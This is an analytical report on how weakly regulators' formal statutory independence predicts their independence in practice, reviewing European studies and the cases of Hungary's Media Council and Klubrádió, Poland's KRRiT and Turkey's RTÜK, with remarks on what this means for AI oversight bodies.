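A high score such as Hungary's 0.79 is limited evidence that a regulator behaves independently. Political scientists have scored the statutes of many regulators, measured the same regulators' conduct separately, and found at best a weak link between the two. The link is clearer after adjusting for the country a regulator works in. But on one measure of conduct, the party ties of appointees, regulators with higher scores tend to do worse.

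### Sixteen regulators in detail

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared the statutes and conduct of 16 West European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. The measure of conduct was unusually full. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, it covered how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, how partisan the nominations were, how politically vulnerable the agency was, and how much politicians influenced its budget, its organisation and the regulation itself. This comes close to the definition of actual independence, but the data are very laborious to collect, so the sample is small.

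Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small samples, to test whether formal independence is necessary or sufficient for independence in practice. Each regulator gets two membership scores from 0 to 1, one for the group of formally independent agencies and one for the group of agencies independent in practice. Formal independence is necessary if no regulator scores higher in practice than on paper, and sufficient if none scores lower. Maggetti found that it was neither. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and the Swedish competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong statutes but did not seem to have much independence in practice.

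Hanretty and Koop correlated Maggetti's measure with the formal scores. The correlation was 0.23 for Gilardi's index and 0.34 for their own, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores account for about 5 per cent and 12 per cent of the variation in conduct (the squares of the correlations). Neither correlation is statistically significant. With only 16 regulators, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the usual level, so the sample could easily miss a moderate link. A 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.34 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.34 may be due to chance, although Hanretty and Koop take it as indirect support for dropping the four questions that failed in their model.

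A statute alone may not make a regulator independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators tended to be independent of politicians when they were older, or when a strong statute was combined with several veto players. AI oversight bodies are all young, so if age matters, a strong statute may do less for them than for a long-established regulator.

### Eighty-seven regulators and their chief executives

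In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop collected the dates of office of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. The larger sample required a cruder measure of independence in practice, which combined how often chief executives are replaced (the turnover rate) with how often they leave soon after a change of government (the vulnerability index). On this scale the average regulator scores 1, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 0.82.

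They then estimated how this measure varied with formal independence, holding other factors constant. The table shows the results of their simpler model. The last column is each coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its factor, so that factors on different scales can be compared.

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in actual independence per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
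| Formal independence, from 0 to 1 | 1.05 (0.34) | 0.23 |
| Rule of law, on a World Bank index | 1.23 (0.19) | 0.49 |
| Number of veto players | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.28 |

All three coefficients are statistically significant. The rule of law matters about twice as much as the statute, and one standard deviation in it is roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. The political importance of a regulator's field made no difference in any of Hanretty and Koop's models, although they had expected politicians to interfere more in fields they care about. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but they measured importance by the ministry in charge, which is a poor guide to the importance of a single contentious regulator.

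Greece's financial regulator shows how little a statute can do by itself. After the 2004 election, a new government replaced its entire board. Hanretty and Koop asked what would make it as independent as BaFin, which scores almost 2.25 higher on their scale. Moving from the weakest possible statute to the strongest adds only about 1.05. To close the gap, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample.

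According to a footnote in the same study, the correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, or practically nothing, before any adjustment for country. This figure matters more to an assessor than the table does, because someone who knows only a statute's score is also comparing regulators without that adjustment. A likely explanation is that governments write the strongest clauses where other protections are weakest, as Gilardi argued in the case of veto players, so strong statutes and weak surroundings cancel out. Ennser-Jedenastik, in *Credibility vs. Control*, found that formal independence was also negatively correlated with the rule of law.

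The adjusted result is also somewhat fragile. Hanretty and Koop counted a head's departure as political if it came within six months of a change of government. When they extended the window to nine or twelve months, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed significance even at the lenient 10 per cent level. Some of the link may also come from how the index is built, since five of its 22 questions concern how long the head serves or what can end the term, and a law that grants long terms will tend to reduce turnover whatever politicians do. Hanretty and Koop answer that few of the questions bear on the head's appointment and dismissal, and that many heads left before their terms ended.

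A harder problem is that a head may stay because the government is content with their decisions. In December 2006 the Portuguese government capped the 2007 rise in electricity network tariffs at 6 per cent, overruling the energy regulator, which had proposed up to 16 per cent. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, the regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest the same day, and within weeks the government appointed a former state secretary from earlier Socialist cabinets. The turnover rate rightly counts this departure against the regulator's independence, but the regulator would have scored better if Vasconcelos had accepted the cap and stayed.

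### Stronger statutes and more party appointments

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2015) examines the party ties of about 700 people appointed to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013, including deputies and board members as well as heads. It counts appointees as tied to a party if they had held public or party office, stood as candidates, worked as politicians' aides or joined the party, or if the press described them as close to it.

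Ennser-Jedenastik sorted the appointees into fifths by the formal independence of their agencies, using only the head and board blocks of Gilardi's index. The share with ties to a governing party was 14 per cent in the lowest fifth, 20 to 22 per cent in the middle three and 35 per cent in the highest. The pattern held after adjusting for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law, political constraints and the country. The estimated chance that an appointee was a government ally rose from 3 per cent at the lowest score in the data, 0 out of 100, to 26 per cent at the highest, 87.

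The Hungarian Media Act averages 0.65 on those two blocks, which would put it just inside the top fifth of a sample that contains no Hungarian regulators.

Ennser-Jedenastik argues that politicians who can no longer tell a regulator what to do have more reason to choose someone who will not need orders. Causation could also run the other way, if countries with a habit of patronage write strong statutes to reassure investors. This is less likely because the pattern also appears among agencies within the same country, but Ennser-Jedenastik warns that observational data can rarely establish a cause.

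The finding is weaker for agency heads alone. In *Credibility vs. Control*, which follows some 300 heads, government allies made up 20 per cent of appointees at agencies with low formal independence, 29 per cent at those with medium and 23 per cent at those with high. The relationship was not significant even when the study counted allies of any party (p = 0.33). This was a simple comparison on a smaller sample, so it does not refute the larger study. The claim holds for the leadership as a whole but remains unproven for agency heads.

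The same study found that strong clauses protect agency heads once they are in office. At agencies with average formal independence, heads with ties to an opposition party had 3.8 times the removal risk of non-partisan heads one year after appointment, and 1.7 times the risk after three years. At one year, the difference was significant only at agencies scoring below 49 out of 100. These results rest on few cases. Two years after appointment, only 25 heads with opposition ties were at agencies where those ties raised the risk of removal.

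Both results can occur under a statute that works exactly as written, because limits on dismissal protect loyalists as well as opponents. Which result an assessor sees depends on who made the appointments.

A party tie is also only a risk factor, since a former candidate may decide cases impartially and a professor with no party record may be eager to please the government. A low share of party appointments at weakly protected agencies doesn't show that those agencies are independent, because a minister who can issue instructions has less need of an ally in the post. For the same reason, a leadership of career scientists would be weak evidence that an AI institute inside a ministry is independent.

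### The same gap in the courts

Judges have had formal protection for much longer than most regulators, so courts can help show whether the weak link between law and practice is specific to regulation. In *Judicial Independence*, Hayo and Voigt (2024) used worldwide data from 1950 to 2018 and found that courts very commonly had less independence in practice than in law. The gap was smaller in countries with more veto players, a freer press and more democracy, and larger in corrupt ones. They also cite evidence that legal and actual independence move together in the long term, which suggests that legal text can gradually affect practice.

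In *Judicial Independence in the EU*, Gutmann and Voigt found that citizens perceived less judicial independence in member states with more of the laws meant to secure it. Politics and differences between legal systems did not explain this, so they turned to culture, particularly generalised trust, or people's readiness to trust strangers. Perceived independence may be a flawed measure, because people who trust strangers may also trust their courts without knowing much about them. But the result resembles the near-zero correlation among regulators, and it would also fit the explanation that countries legislate for independence where they cannot take it for granted.

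### Broadcasters and AI bodies

None of the studies of regulators above covers broadcasting as a separate field. Maggetti's sample includes Italy's AGCOM and Austria's RTR as telecoms regulators, though both also have broadcasting duties. The studies cover Western Europe's established democracies, and most cover the same seven fields as Gilardi's original sample. Hanretty and Koop expect the rule of law to matter in newer democracies too, and they cite evidence that Latin American regulators are less independent than West European ones. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it leaves open whether a statute's own effect would be larger or smaller in those democracies.

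For broadcasting, the closest evidence is Irion's *The independence of media regulatory authorities* (2024), which draws on surveys of Europe's media regulators. Irion concludes that greater formal independence does not bring a proportionate increase in actual independence, and that factors outside the law are decisive. This agrees with the other research, but it gives an assessor no figure to apply to a particular media regulator.

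None of these samples includes an AI oversight body. Many such bodies have had only one or two heads, too few for a meaningful turnover rate, and some have no statute to score. Applying the coefficients to them assumes that a government treats a model-testing institute much as it treats an energy regulator. The biggest difference may be in what the government gains by interfering, since an energy regulator's independence reassures investors the government wants to attract.

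Studies of regulators' results do not settle how well a statute's score predicts independence in practice. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, found no correlation between the independence of national competition agencies and either foreign investment or inflation. But *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) reports that competition authorities in 30 OECD countries did better work where they had more formal independence. The finding about quality is more relevant, because investment and inflation depend on far more than competition policy. Still, an authority that does excellent work on average can favour the government in a particular merger that matters to the prime minister.

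### What a strong statute does to the chance of capture

None of these researchers sorted regulators into captured and independent ones, so nobody knows how often a captured regulator has a strong statute. The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that 30 of 100 regulators are captured, and that 60 per cent of the captured regulators (18) and 80 per cent of the independent ones (56) have strong statutes. Then 18 of the 74 regulators with strong statutes are captured, or about 24 per cent, compared with 12 of the 26 with weak statutes, or about 46 per cent. An assessor who initially put the chance of capture at 30 per cent should therefore lower it only to 24 per cent after reading a strong statute, but raise it to 46 per cent after reading a weak one. A weak statute changes the estimate more because fewer independent regulators have one.

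These invented rates imply a correlation of 0.21 between having a strong statute and being independent. Hanretty and Koop found a similar correlation, 0.23, between Gilardi's index and Maggetti's measure, so the rates do not unduly understate how well statutes predict independence.

Half of the same 100 regulators work in countries where the rule of law is strong, and 5 of those 50 are captured. The other 50 work in countries where it is weak, and 25 of them are captured. The 60 and 80 per cent rates are the same in both groups.

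| Rule of law | Statute | Captured | Independent | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 3 | 36 | 8% |
| Strong | Weak | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Weak | Strong | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Weak | Weak | 10 | 5 | 67% |

A regulator with a strong statute in a country with weak rule of law is more than twice as likely to be captured as one with a weak statute in a country with strong rule of law. If an assessor can find out only one of the two, the strength of the country's rule of law is more useful to know.

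The rule of law can also hide the statute's effect. Governments in the law-abiding countries might see little need for independence clauses, so that only 1 of their 5 captured regulators and 18 of their 45 independent ones had strong statutes. If the other group stayed the same, 16 of the 54 regulators with strong statutes would be captured, and 14 of the 46 with weak ones, or about 30 per cent of each. The correlation across all 100 regulators would fall almost to zero, close to the 0.03 in Hanretty and Koop's footnote. But within each group, regulators with strong statutes would still be captured less often than those with weak ones, at 5 per cent against 13 in the law-abiding countries and 43 per cent against 67 in the others.

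## Hungary's Media Council, 2010 to 2026

Hungary's media law scored 0.79 on Gilardi's index, yet one party chose every member of the Media Council from 2010 until 2026. A new government with an equally large majority then removed them all at once. Before that, the Council had taken Klubrádió off the air, and the resulting lawsuits produced a detailed record of its reasoning.

### How one party filled every seat

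Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to pass the media law that created NMHH and the five-member Media Council (Nemeth, *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, 2025).

The law's two-thirds rule for electing Council members would normally force a government to bargain with the opposition, because few governments hold that many seats. But Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), had two thirds of the seats in 2010 and won 133 of 199 in 2018, so they could elect the first Council in 2010 and four new members in 2019 without opposition votes.

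The chair also needed a two-thirds vote, but the candidate was the president of NMHH, whom the prime minister had chosen, and the prime minister led the party that held the votes.

Nemeth writes that Fidesz made all the personnel decisions, citing a 2023 study that the media lawyer Gábor Polyák co-wrote. Polyák now chairs the Council, so his studies of the old Council come from someone with a stake in the matter. However, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner independently reported the same about the 2019 appointments.

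Mónika Karas, who had chaired the Council since 2013, resigned in late 2021. Her nine-year term would have run until the summer of 2022, a few months after the next election, whose winner would have chosen her successor. Her resignation let the sitting majority choose instead, and it appointed András Koltay, a law professor and former Council member, whose nine-year term would have lasted until late 2030. Fidesz won the 2022 election anyway, so the timing made little difference until 2026.

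Karas's resignation was lawful, whatever the reasons for it, and a check of the statute would not have revealed it. The vulnerability index would also miss it, because Karas left before an election rather than after one.

### The Council's decisions

Nemeth reports that the Council often decided radio tenders without debate or a dissenting vote. He also cites a count by Mérték, a Hungarian media watchdog that Polyák helped lead, in which 75 per cent of tenders between 2018 and 2021 went to stations serving Fidesz's interests. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who applied. If critical stations rarely bid, an impartial regulator might have produced a similar share, although stations may also stop bidding when they expect to lose.

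The Council also ruled on media mergers. In 2011 it blocked a merger between two foreign newspaper publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier. They had to sell a large part of their portfolio, and investors friendly to Fidesz acquired much of it. In 2017 the Council blocked a merger between the television company RTL and the publisher Central Digital Média.

Either decision could be ordinary competition policy, but both look worse next to the handling of KESMA, a foundation that brought hundreds of pro-government outlets under one owner. No authority investigated that merger, because the government had classed it as being of national strategic importance. Since that classification prevented regulators from reviewing the merger, the case is evidence about the government's conduct more than the Council's.

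### Klubrádió loses its frequency

The Council and Klubrádió were in conflict long before 2020. Rucz lists refused contracts, delayed decisions and lost licences outside Budapest, and says the Council once objected that the station had not signed the empty back pages of a contract. Mérték's *Summary of the Case of Klub Radio* (2012) describes a first-instance ruling that the Council had unlawfully refused to sign a contract with the station. The judgment took the place of the contract, and the Council appealed.

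Klubrádió lost a separate tender, for 95.3 MHz, to a competitor by a few points. Part of each bidder's score was based on objective criteria. The rest depended on the Council's opinion of the proposed programme schedule, so the station had reason to suspect bias but little means of proving it.

The disputes ended in 2014 with a seven-year contract for another Budapest frequency, 92.9 MHz, which Klubrádió could use without paying a fee. The contract was due to expire on 14 February 2021, and the station applied for renewal on 8 November 2019.

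The Council issued the refusal on 8 September 2020, and the Budapest Regional Court upheld it in February 2021. According to the court's judgment, the grounds were as follows. In April 2017 the Council found that Klubrádió had broken its duty to submit monthly figures on its broadcasting quotas. In November 2017 it found another breach, covering 27 March to 3 May. Because the two fell within 365 days of each other, the Council recorded the later one as a repeated breach.

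Klubrádió was fined over its late reports of 2017. It said it had only been late with the figures and that the law set no exact deadline, but it did not challenge either decision at the time. Three years later, section 48(7) of the Media Act ruled out renewing its licence because the breach had been repeated.

Sorbán's account of the case also lists an unauthorised network connection in 2014. But according to the Budapest court, the Council relied on its November 2017 decision to bar renewal.

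Klubrádió could still bid for the frequency. The Council opened a tender on 4 November 2020 and received three bids, but the other two failed, leaving Klubrádió as the only bidder. On 10 March 2021 the Council also declared Klubrádió's bid invalid and closed the tender without a winner. The station's old contract had already expired, and it had been broadcasting only online since February.

The Curia of Hungary's *Final judgment in the Klubrádió frequency tender case* gives three grounds for the rejection:

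- **A repeat that was not a repeat.** The bid listed a programme called "Morning Quick Repeat" as a repeat. The station planned to re-edit it before the second broadcast, which took it outside the definition in the call for tenders.
- **A factual error about another programme.** According to ECPMF's *On national day, new hope that Klubrádió may return to airwaves*, the bid gave one show's length as 45 minutes when it was 50.
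- **The station's finances.** Klubrádió had had a negative net worth for five years, meaning that it owed more than it owned. It relied partly on donations from listeners, which the courts did not regard as predictable income.

Any one of these would have been enough to invalidate the bid. Sorbán mentions a September 2021 judgment of the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, in discussing the refused renewal, but that judgment concerned only the tender. The Constitutional Court rejected the station's complaint in February 2022.

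### The Council's defence

The Media Council argued that it had no choice under the law. The Hungarian government made the same argument in its reply to the Council of Europe, *Position statement concerning the alert n° 105/2020*, written in consultation with NMHH. The government said the law ruled out renewal "under any circumstances" after repeated breaches. It added that Klubrádió had already broadcast for ten years, counting its time on the earlier frequency, while other stations got seven.

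The Council also explained why it could not let the station correct its bid. In NMHH's *Court ruling confirms invalidity of Klubrádió's tender* (2021), the authority reported the Budapest court's view that a correction would have required a new programme schedule, which would have been unfair to competitors. The Curia went further and held that the Media Act's diversity clauses could not excuse an invalid bid. After that judgment, in *The Curia confirmed the Media Council decision in the Klubrádió case* (2021), NMHH blamed the station for submitting an incorrect and contradictory tender.

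This defence is strong for the renewal decision, because a repeated breach on file would have required even a council that favoured the station to refuse. Any discretion probably lay in the earlier decision, in 2017. The Budapest court explained that two breaches do not count as repeated unless a Council decision expressly says so. Klubrádió argued that the Act does not define a minor breach, so the Council's own practice determined which breaches were minor. A regulator that treated a friendly station's late report as minor would never have to refuse that station a renewal on that ground.

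Klubrádió tried to prove unequal treatment by telling the Budapest court that the Council had renewed the licences of three other broadcasters with repeated breaches. The Council replied that those cases involved different facts and rules, and that the court could not review them anyway.

The court agreed that it could review only the decision before it. It also said the Council's published decisions did not support the station's conclusion, but its ruling does not compare the four cases. The allegation of selective enforcement therefore remained untested, even though the Council won. Someone outside the case could still test it by comparing the same published decisions.

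The government also defended the refusal in public. In May 2021 Zoltán Kovács, the state secretary responsible for its international communication, published *Hungary is not a semi-dictatorship, Klubrádió didn't comply with the rules*, a reply to an article by the station's president, András Arató. This is weak evidence of control, because a government may defend any lawful decision, but it did little to make the Council look separate from the government.

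### The Court of Justice's judgment

The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice in case C-92/23. In April 2025 Advocate General Rantos, the Court's adviser in the case, concluded that Hungary had broken EU law, and on 26 February 2026 the Grand Chamber upheld most of the Commission's complaints. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU case C‑92/23 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces the operative part of the judgment, which lists what the Court formally decided. The table separates parliament's actions from the Media Council's.

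| What the Court condemned | Whose act | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic bar on renewal after a repeated breach, however minor (s. 48(7)) | Parliament | Proportionality; freedom of expression |
| The refusal to renew, September 2020 | Media Council | Proportionality; freedom of expression |
| The delay before that refusal | Media Council | Good administration |
| The tender conditions and the rejection of the bid | Media Council | Proportionality; transparency; freedom of expression |
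| The late start of the tender | Media Council | Good administration |
| The ban on temporary licences for stations refused renewal in this way (s. 65(11)) | Parliament | Proportionality |

The Court accepted that the Council had no discretion over the renewal, and treated this as the main fault in the law. A rule that prevents the regulator from considering how serious a breach was will lead to decisions that violate freedom of expression, such as the refusal to renew.

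The Council cannot defend everything on the list as merely applying the statute, however. EU rules gave it six weeks to decide on the renewal, but it took ten months. It also opened the tender too late to reach a decision before the station's licence expired. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the call for tenders set no condition about net worth, and bidders could not reasonably have inferred one.

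Hungary also argued that the station had not been silenced, since anyone could still listen to it online. According to Rucz, the Court looked at the practical effect and found that losing an established audience and a proven business model was itself an interference with media freedom.

### What the Court left open

The Commission had not asked the Court to rule on the Council's independence, and the Court declared no breach concerning it. The Commission based its complaints on EU rules for allocating frequencies, general principles such as proportionality, and freedom of expression. It did not invoke the telecoms provision on regulators' independence that had decided the Italian frequency case. Human Rights Watch says in *EU Court Rebukes Hungary Over Radio License Cancellation* (2026) that Hungary's media regulator lacks independence, but the Court made no such finding.

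Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands intervened on the Commission's side and urged the Court to consider the wider context. Belgium cited critical reports on Hungarian media from several organisations, including the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, whose 2023 country report Polyák co-wrote. Hungary answered that neither the station's politics nor the context mattered, only whether the decision was proportionate.

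On freedom of expression, the Court judged the refusal on the terms Hungary had proposed and found it disproportionate "regardless of the context in which that decision was taken". Because the Court did not need to establish a political motive, its judgment is harder to attack, but it does not prove that there was one.

The Commission had also alleged that the Council discriminated against Klubrádió. The Court did not declare this either, though Rucz and Sorbán both write as though it agreed. The operative part lists proportionality and good administration among the principles that Hungary breached, but not non-discrimination. The Court dismissed the rest of the Commission's action and left the Commission to pay a fifth of its own costs.

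An assessor can therefore cite C-92/23 to show that the Council's decisions and the law behind them were unlawful. Evidence that the Council served Fidesz has to come from other sources, chiefly the appointments, the merger decisions and the long series of disputes with one critical station.

### The new majority replaces the Council

Tisza's two-thirds majority mattered more to the Council than the change of government, because Hungary's constitution requires a two-thirds vote to change the rules on the media regulator. With an ordinary majority, Magyar's government would have had to work with the four members elected in 2019 until late 2028 and with Koltay until late 2030.

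Act XXI of 2026 ended the members' mandates on 27 June. Koltay lost the presidency of NMHH on 1 July, about halfway through his term.

Independence clauses are meant to prevent this kind of interference. Article 30 of the audiovisual directive allows a state to dismiss a regulator's members if they no longer meet conditions set in advance by national law, and it makes no exception for members chosen by a single party. The Court of Justice had already ruled against Hungary in 2014, in case C-288/12, for cutting short the term of its data protection commissioner through a reorganisation.

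The argument for replacing the old Council is that it had never met Article 30's standard, so leaving it in place would have prolonged the breach for years. The argument is serious, but any later government with two thirds of the seats could make it about the current Council. Its strength depends on whether the new appointment rules make a one-party Council less likely.

The new open competitions, which assess candidates' professional qualifications, address the complaint that nominations were opaque. One party could still decide the result, because someone has to judge the candidates and parliament still votes.

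The same act deals with this problem more directly in public broadcasting. It sets up an Independent Public Media Board to oversee the broadcaster's finances and independence. The governing party nominates three members, the opposition three, and professional media organisations three. Sorbán mentions no such quota for the Media Council. If the new Council has none, the opposition's influence over it still depends on how many parliamentary seats it wins.

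The new Council took almost three months to complete. On 22 September parliament elected Polyák as chair of the Council, which now has seven members. Magyar Nemzet's *Bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól Pressman pénzosztó embere* (2026) reports that Tisza's majority elected him. The newspaper, which has long supported Fidesz, calls Polyák a left-wing lawyer who had appeared alongside the former prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány and later Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime minister in 2022.

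Those ties are to opponents of Fidesz, not to Tisza, so on their own they would not make Polyák an ally of the governing party by Ennser-Jedenastik's measure. They do show that the new majority chose a known critic of the old one. But Polyák, a media lawyer who had spent years documenting the Council's faults, was also an obvious candidate on professional grounds, and it is hard to separate that explanation from the political one.

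In Népszava's *Polyák Gábor* (2026), an interview published the day after the vote, the new chair said that how people vote cannot be a factor in judging a tender. The interview also lists a new, transparent system of media subsidies among the urgent tasks.

Act XXI gives NMHH a new source of power, a Press Fund that it will manage and use to make grants to independent outlets. The old Council could hurt a critical station by refusing it a frequency, but the new authority will also be able to help outlets it likes. As with licences, an assessor will need to check who receives grants and who applied and got nothing.

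### What has become of the frequency

The judgment obliges Hungary to end the breach, but it did not return Klubrádió's frequency. If Hungary does not comply, the Commission can ask the Court for financial penalties. According to Sorbán, the station can ask the Hungarian courts for a retrial and claim damages.

A Klubrádió reporter asked the new government what it would do about the judgment. Its spokeswoman, Éva Magyar, replied that the case had not yet been on the cabinet's agenda. If the cabinet assigned frequencies itself, it would be interfering in the Council's work.

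In October 2026 Polyák apologised to Klubrádió. He did not think the station was automatically entitled to a frequency, and said it could compete in a new tender (Molnár, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*, 2026). Klubrádió's president disagreed. The station's view is that Hungary will have failed to carry out the judgment if Klubrádió does not win (Budai, *Bocsánatot kért a Médiatanács a Klubrádiótól*, 2026).

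By November the Council was considering tenders for three Budapest frequencies. Ancsy (2026), in *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*, reports that the first call, for a talk station, could appear early in 2027 and that the winner could be on air by mid-year. By then Klubrádió would have been off FM for more than six years. Polyák said that the Council could not award a frequency as compensation without a tender. He also promised a simpler application process and the authority's first annual list of frequencies open to competition.

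The annual list may be better evidence of independence than the outcome of this one tender, because a Council that publishes its plans in advance has less freedom to choose when a frequency becomes available, and for whom.

On 8 November Bence Rétvári, leader of the KDNP group in parliament, accused Polyák of proposing that the tender give extra points to bidders that had won a lawsuit against the old Council. *A Médiatanács elnökét bírálta a KDNP* (ma.hu, 2026) reports that Rétvári produced minutes of a Council meeting and said the minutes openly acknowledged the advantage to Klubrádió.

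If Rétvári's description of the proposal is accurate, the criterion is neutral in form, since it refers to court judgments, not a station's politics. Its effect would depend on the wording. Klubrádió lost its Hungarian lawsuits over the renewal and the tender, and the Commission, not the station, brought the case in Luxembourg. Klubrádió's win in the earlier contract dispute might count, or the Council might define a lawsuit broadly enough to include C-92/23.

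Compensating a station for an unlawful decision is legitimate, and the Court's judgment gives the Council a reason to do so. But a tender with criteria chosen to suit one bidder is unfair to the others, who had no part in the old Council's decisions. Polyák said the Council was working out how to reconcile a fair procedure with its wish to remedy the wrongs done to Klubrádió. A retrial would separate the two aims, because a court would decide what the station is owed and the Council could then judge all bids by the same criteria.

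## Broadcast regulators in Poland, Turkey and the United States

Fidesz needed two thirds of parliament to fill Hungary's Media Council. Governments in Poland, Turkey and the United States gained influence over their broadcast regulators with smaller majorities, under laws that offer very different levels of protection. Poland's constitution protects its regulator, Turkish law reserves seats for the opposition, and the American statute has no clause on dismissal.

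### Poland: a council that outlasted the government behind it

The Polish constitution requires the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) to protect freedom of speech, the right to information and the public interest in broadcasting. Its members may not belong to a party or a trade union. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chooses two of the five members, the Senate one and the president two, all for six years.

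Poland's appointment system looks harder to capture than Hungary's, because voters elect the three appointing bodies separately. But Law and Justice (PiS) won the presidency and both chambers in 2015, so its camp chose all five members when the old council's term ended in 2016. By the next appointments, in 2022, the opposition controlled the Senate and could choose one member. The PiS-led Sejm and President Andrzej Duda chose the other four, including the new chair, Maciej Świrski.

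The council with five members from one camp decided whether to renew the licence of TVN24, a news channel critical of the government that belonged to the American company Discovery. TVN24 applied in February 2020, and the council granted the renewal on 22 September 2021, four days before the old licence expired. The council defended the delay by citing doubt about whether the channel's ownership was legal. Polish law capped the stake that owners from outside the European Economic Area could hold in a broadcaster, and Discovery held TVN24 through a company registered in the Netherlands. In the same period the Sejm passed a bill that would have closed this route, but Duda vetoed it in December 2021.

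The legal question was real, but it was no easier to answer in September 2021 than nineteen months earlier. During that time the channel had to prepare for losing its licence, and it obtained a Dutch one as a reserve. Someone who checked only the outcome would record that KRRiT renewed the licence of a station critical of the government, and would miss the delay.

Under Świrski, the disputes shifted to fines. Notes from Poland (2025) reports criticism that the regulator disproportionately targeted outlets critical of PiS, including Radio Zet and TOK FM. The regulator fined TVN, the country's largest private television network, 550,000 zlotys (about €128,000) over a documentary on how Pope John Paul II had dealt with clerical abuse. The stated reason was a lack of objectivity and journalistic integrity, a loose standard that could apply to almost any contentious documentary. In 2024 a court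 overturned a fine on Radio Zet, which Świrski had accused of spreading disinformation.

A coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced the PiS government in December 2023, when the council had almost five years left to serve. Coalition deputies accused Świrski of making politically motivated decisions against private media and of withholding money from the public broadcasters after the new government took office. According to Polish Radio, they also accused him of stalling licence renewals for TVN, TVN24, TOK FM and Radio Zet. On 25 July 2025 the Sejm voted by 237 to 179, with 16 abstentions, to bring him before the State Tribunal, which tries the highest state officials. The vote suspended him from his duties.

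Świrski called the case a political attack on free speech and refused to recognise the vote. He relied on a ruling by the Constitutional Tribunal, which critics regard as under PiS influence. The ruling gave KRRiT members the same protection as ministers, whom the Sejm can send to the State Tribunal only by a three-fifths majority. Even counting only the 432 deputies present, that would have required 260 votes.

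Świrski also turned to EU law, asking in *Petition to the European Parliament* for an investigation of the Sejm under Article 30 of the audiovisual directive, which restricts the dismissal of media regulators. KRRiT's *The Polish Sejm is in violation of Article 30* (2025) presents the attempt to suspend him as the breach. Critics of the Hungarian council's appointments had earlier relied on the same article, which was now being used to defend a chair accused of working for the party that had appointed him.

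The argument ended in practice within days of the vote, when the remaining members removed Świrski as chair and replaced him with Agnieszka Glapiak, as Polish Radio's *Polish media regulator ousts chairman Maciej Świrski* (2025) reports. Like Świrski, Glapiak had come to the council through the PiS-led Sejm, so the majority did not change.

A party can control a regulator after losing office if its appointees keep their seats and remain loyal to it. A test of whether a regulator defers to the government would miss this kind of control. KRRiT would pass such a test easily, because it has quarrelled with Tusk's government almost continuously since December 2023. An assessor therefore has to ask whose preferences the regulator follows, which may be those of an opposition party.

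The trade magazine Press reported in *Wniosek o pociągnięcie Świrskiego do odpowiedzialności ugrzązł w Trybunale Stanu* that, a year after the Sejm's vote, the State Tribunal had still not settled which judges would hear Świrski's case. In *Agnieszka Glapiak przez rok uspokoiła sytuację wokół KRRiT*, the magazine judged that the council was no longer at the centre of political disputes, though the experts it consulted thought Glapiak was continuing Świrski's approach in some areas.

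The government's allies then tried to remove the whole council by rejecting its annual report. If both chambers reject the report, the members' terms end, provided the president agrees. In committee in July 2026, Glapiak replied that an independent regulator has no duty to please politicians, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Szefowa KRRiT* (2026). Both chambers rejected the report. President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed for election, did not confirm the end of the term, so the council can stay until autumn 2028, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Prezydent nie skróci kadencji KRRiT. Rada może pracować do jesieni 2028 roku* (2026).

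On Gilardi's index, an annual report that needs parliament's approval scores only 0.33. The Polish rule protects the council better than that score suggests, because three separately elected bodies must agree to end its term. The same rule has kept a majority appointed by PiS's camp in office, against the wishes of the parliament elected in 2023.

In August 2026 the council also accused the European Commission of making an unreliable assessment in its report on the rule of law and of leaving out information that KRRiT had supplied (Wirtualnemedia.pl, *KRRiT uderza w raport Komisji Europejskiej*, 2026).

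### Turkey: the parliamentary majority in miniature

Turkish law describes the Radio and Television Supreme Council (RTÜK) as autonomous and impartial. Parliament elects its nine members from candidates whom the party groups nominate in proportion to their seats, so the opposition gets members without needing anyone's consent. But an alliance with 55 per cent of the seats is entitled to about five members (0.55 × 9 = 4.95), which is a majority of the council.

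A government with a working majority in parliament will therefore normally have a majority on RTÜK too, without bending any rules or dismissing anyone. The selection method gives parties no incentive to nominate people who would vote against them.

RTÜK supervises more than 1,780 radio and television stations, according to a Human Rights Watch report (2020). That report already described punitive sanctions against channels critical of the government, including five-day broadcasting bans on two of them. The penalties grew heavier after March 2025, when the authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's most prominent rival. Coverage of the arrest has since become a central focus of RTÜK's measures, according to the Reuters Institute.

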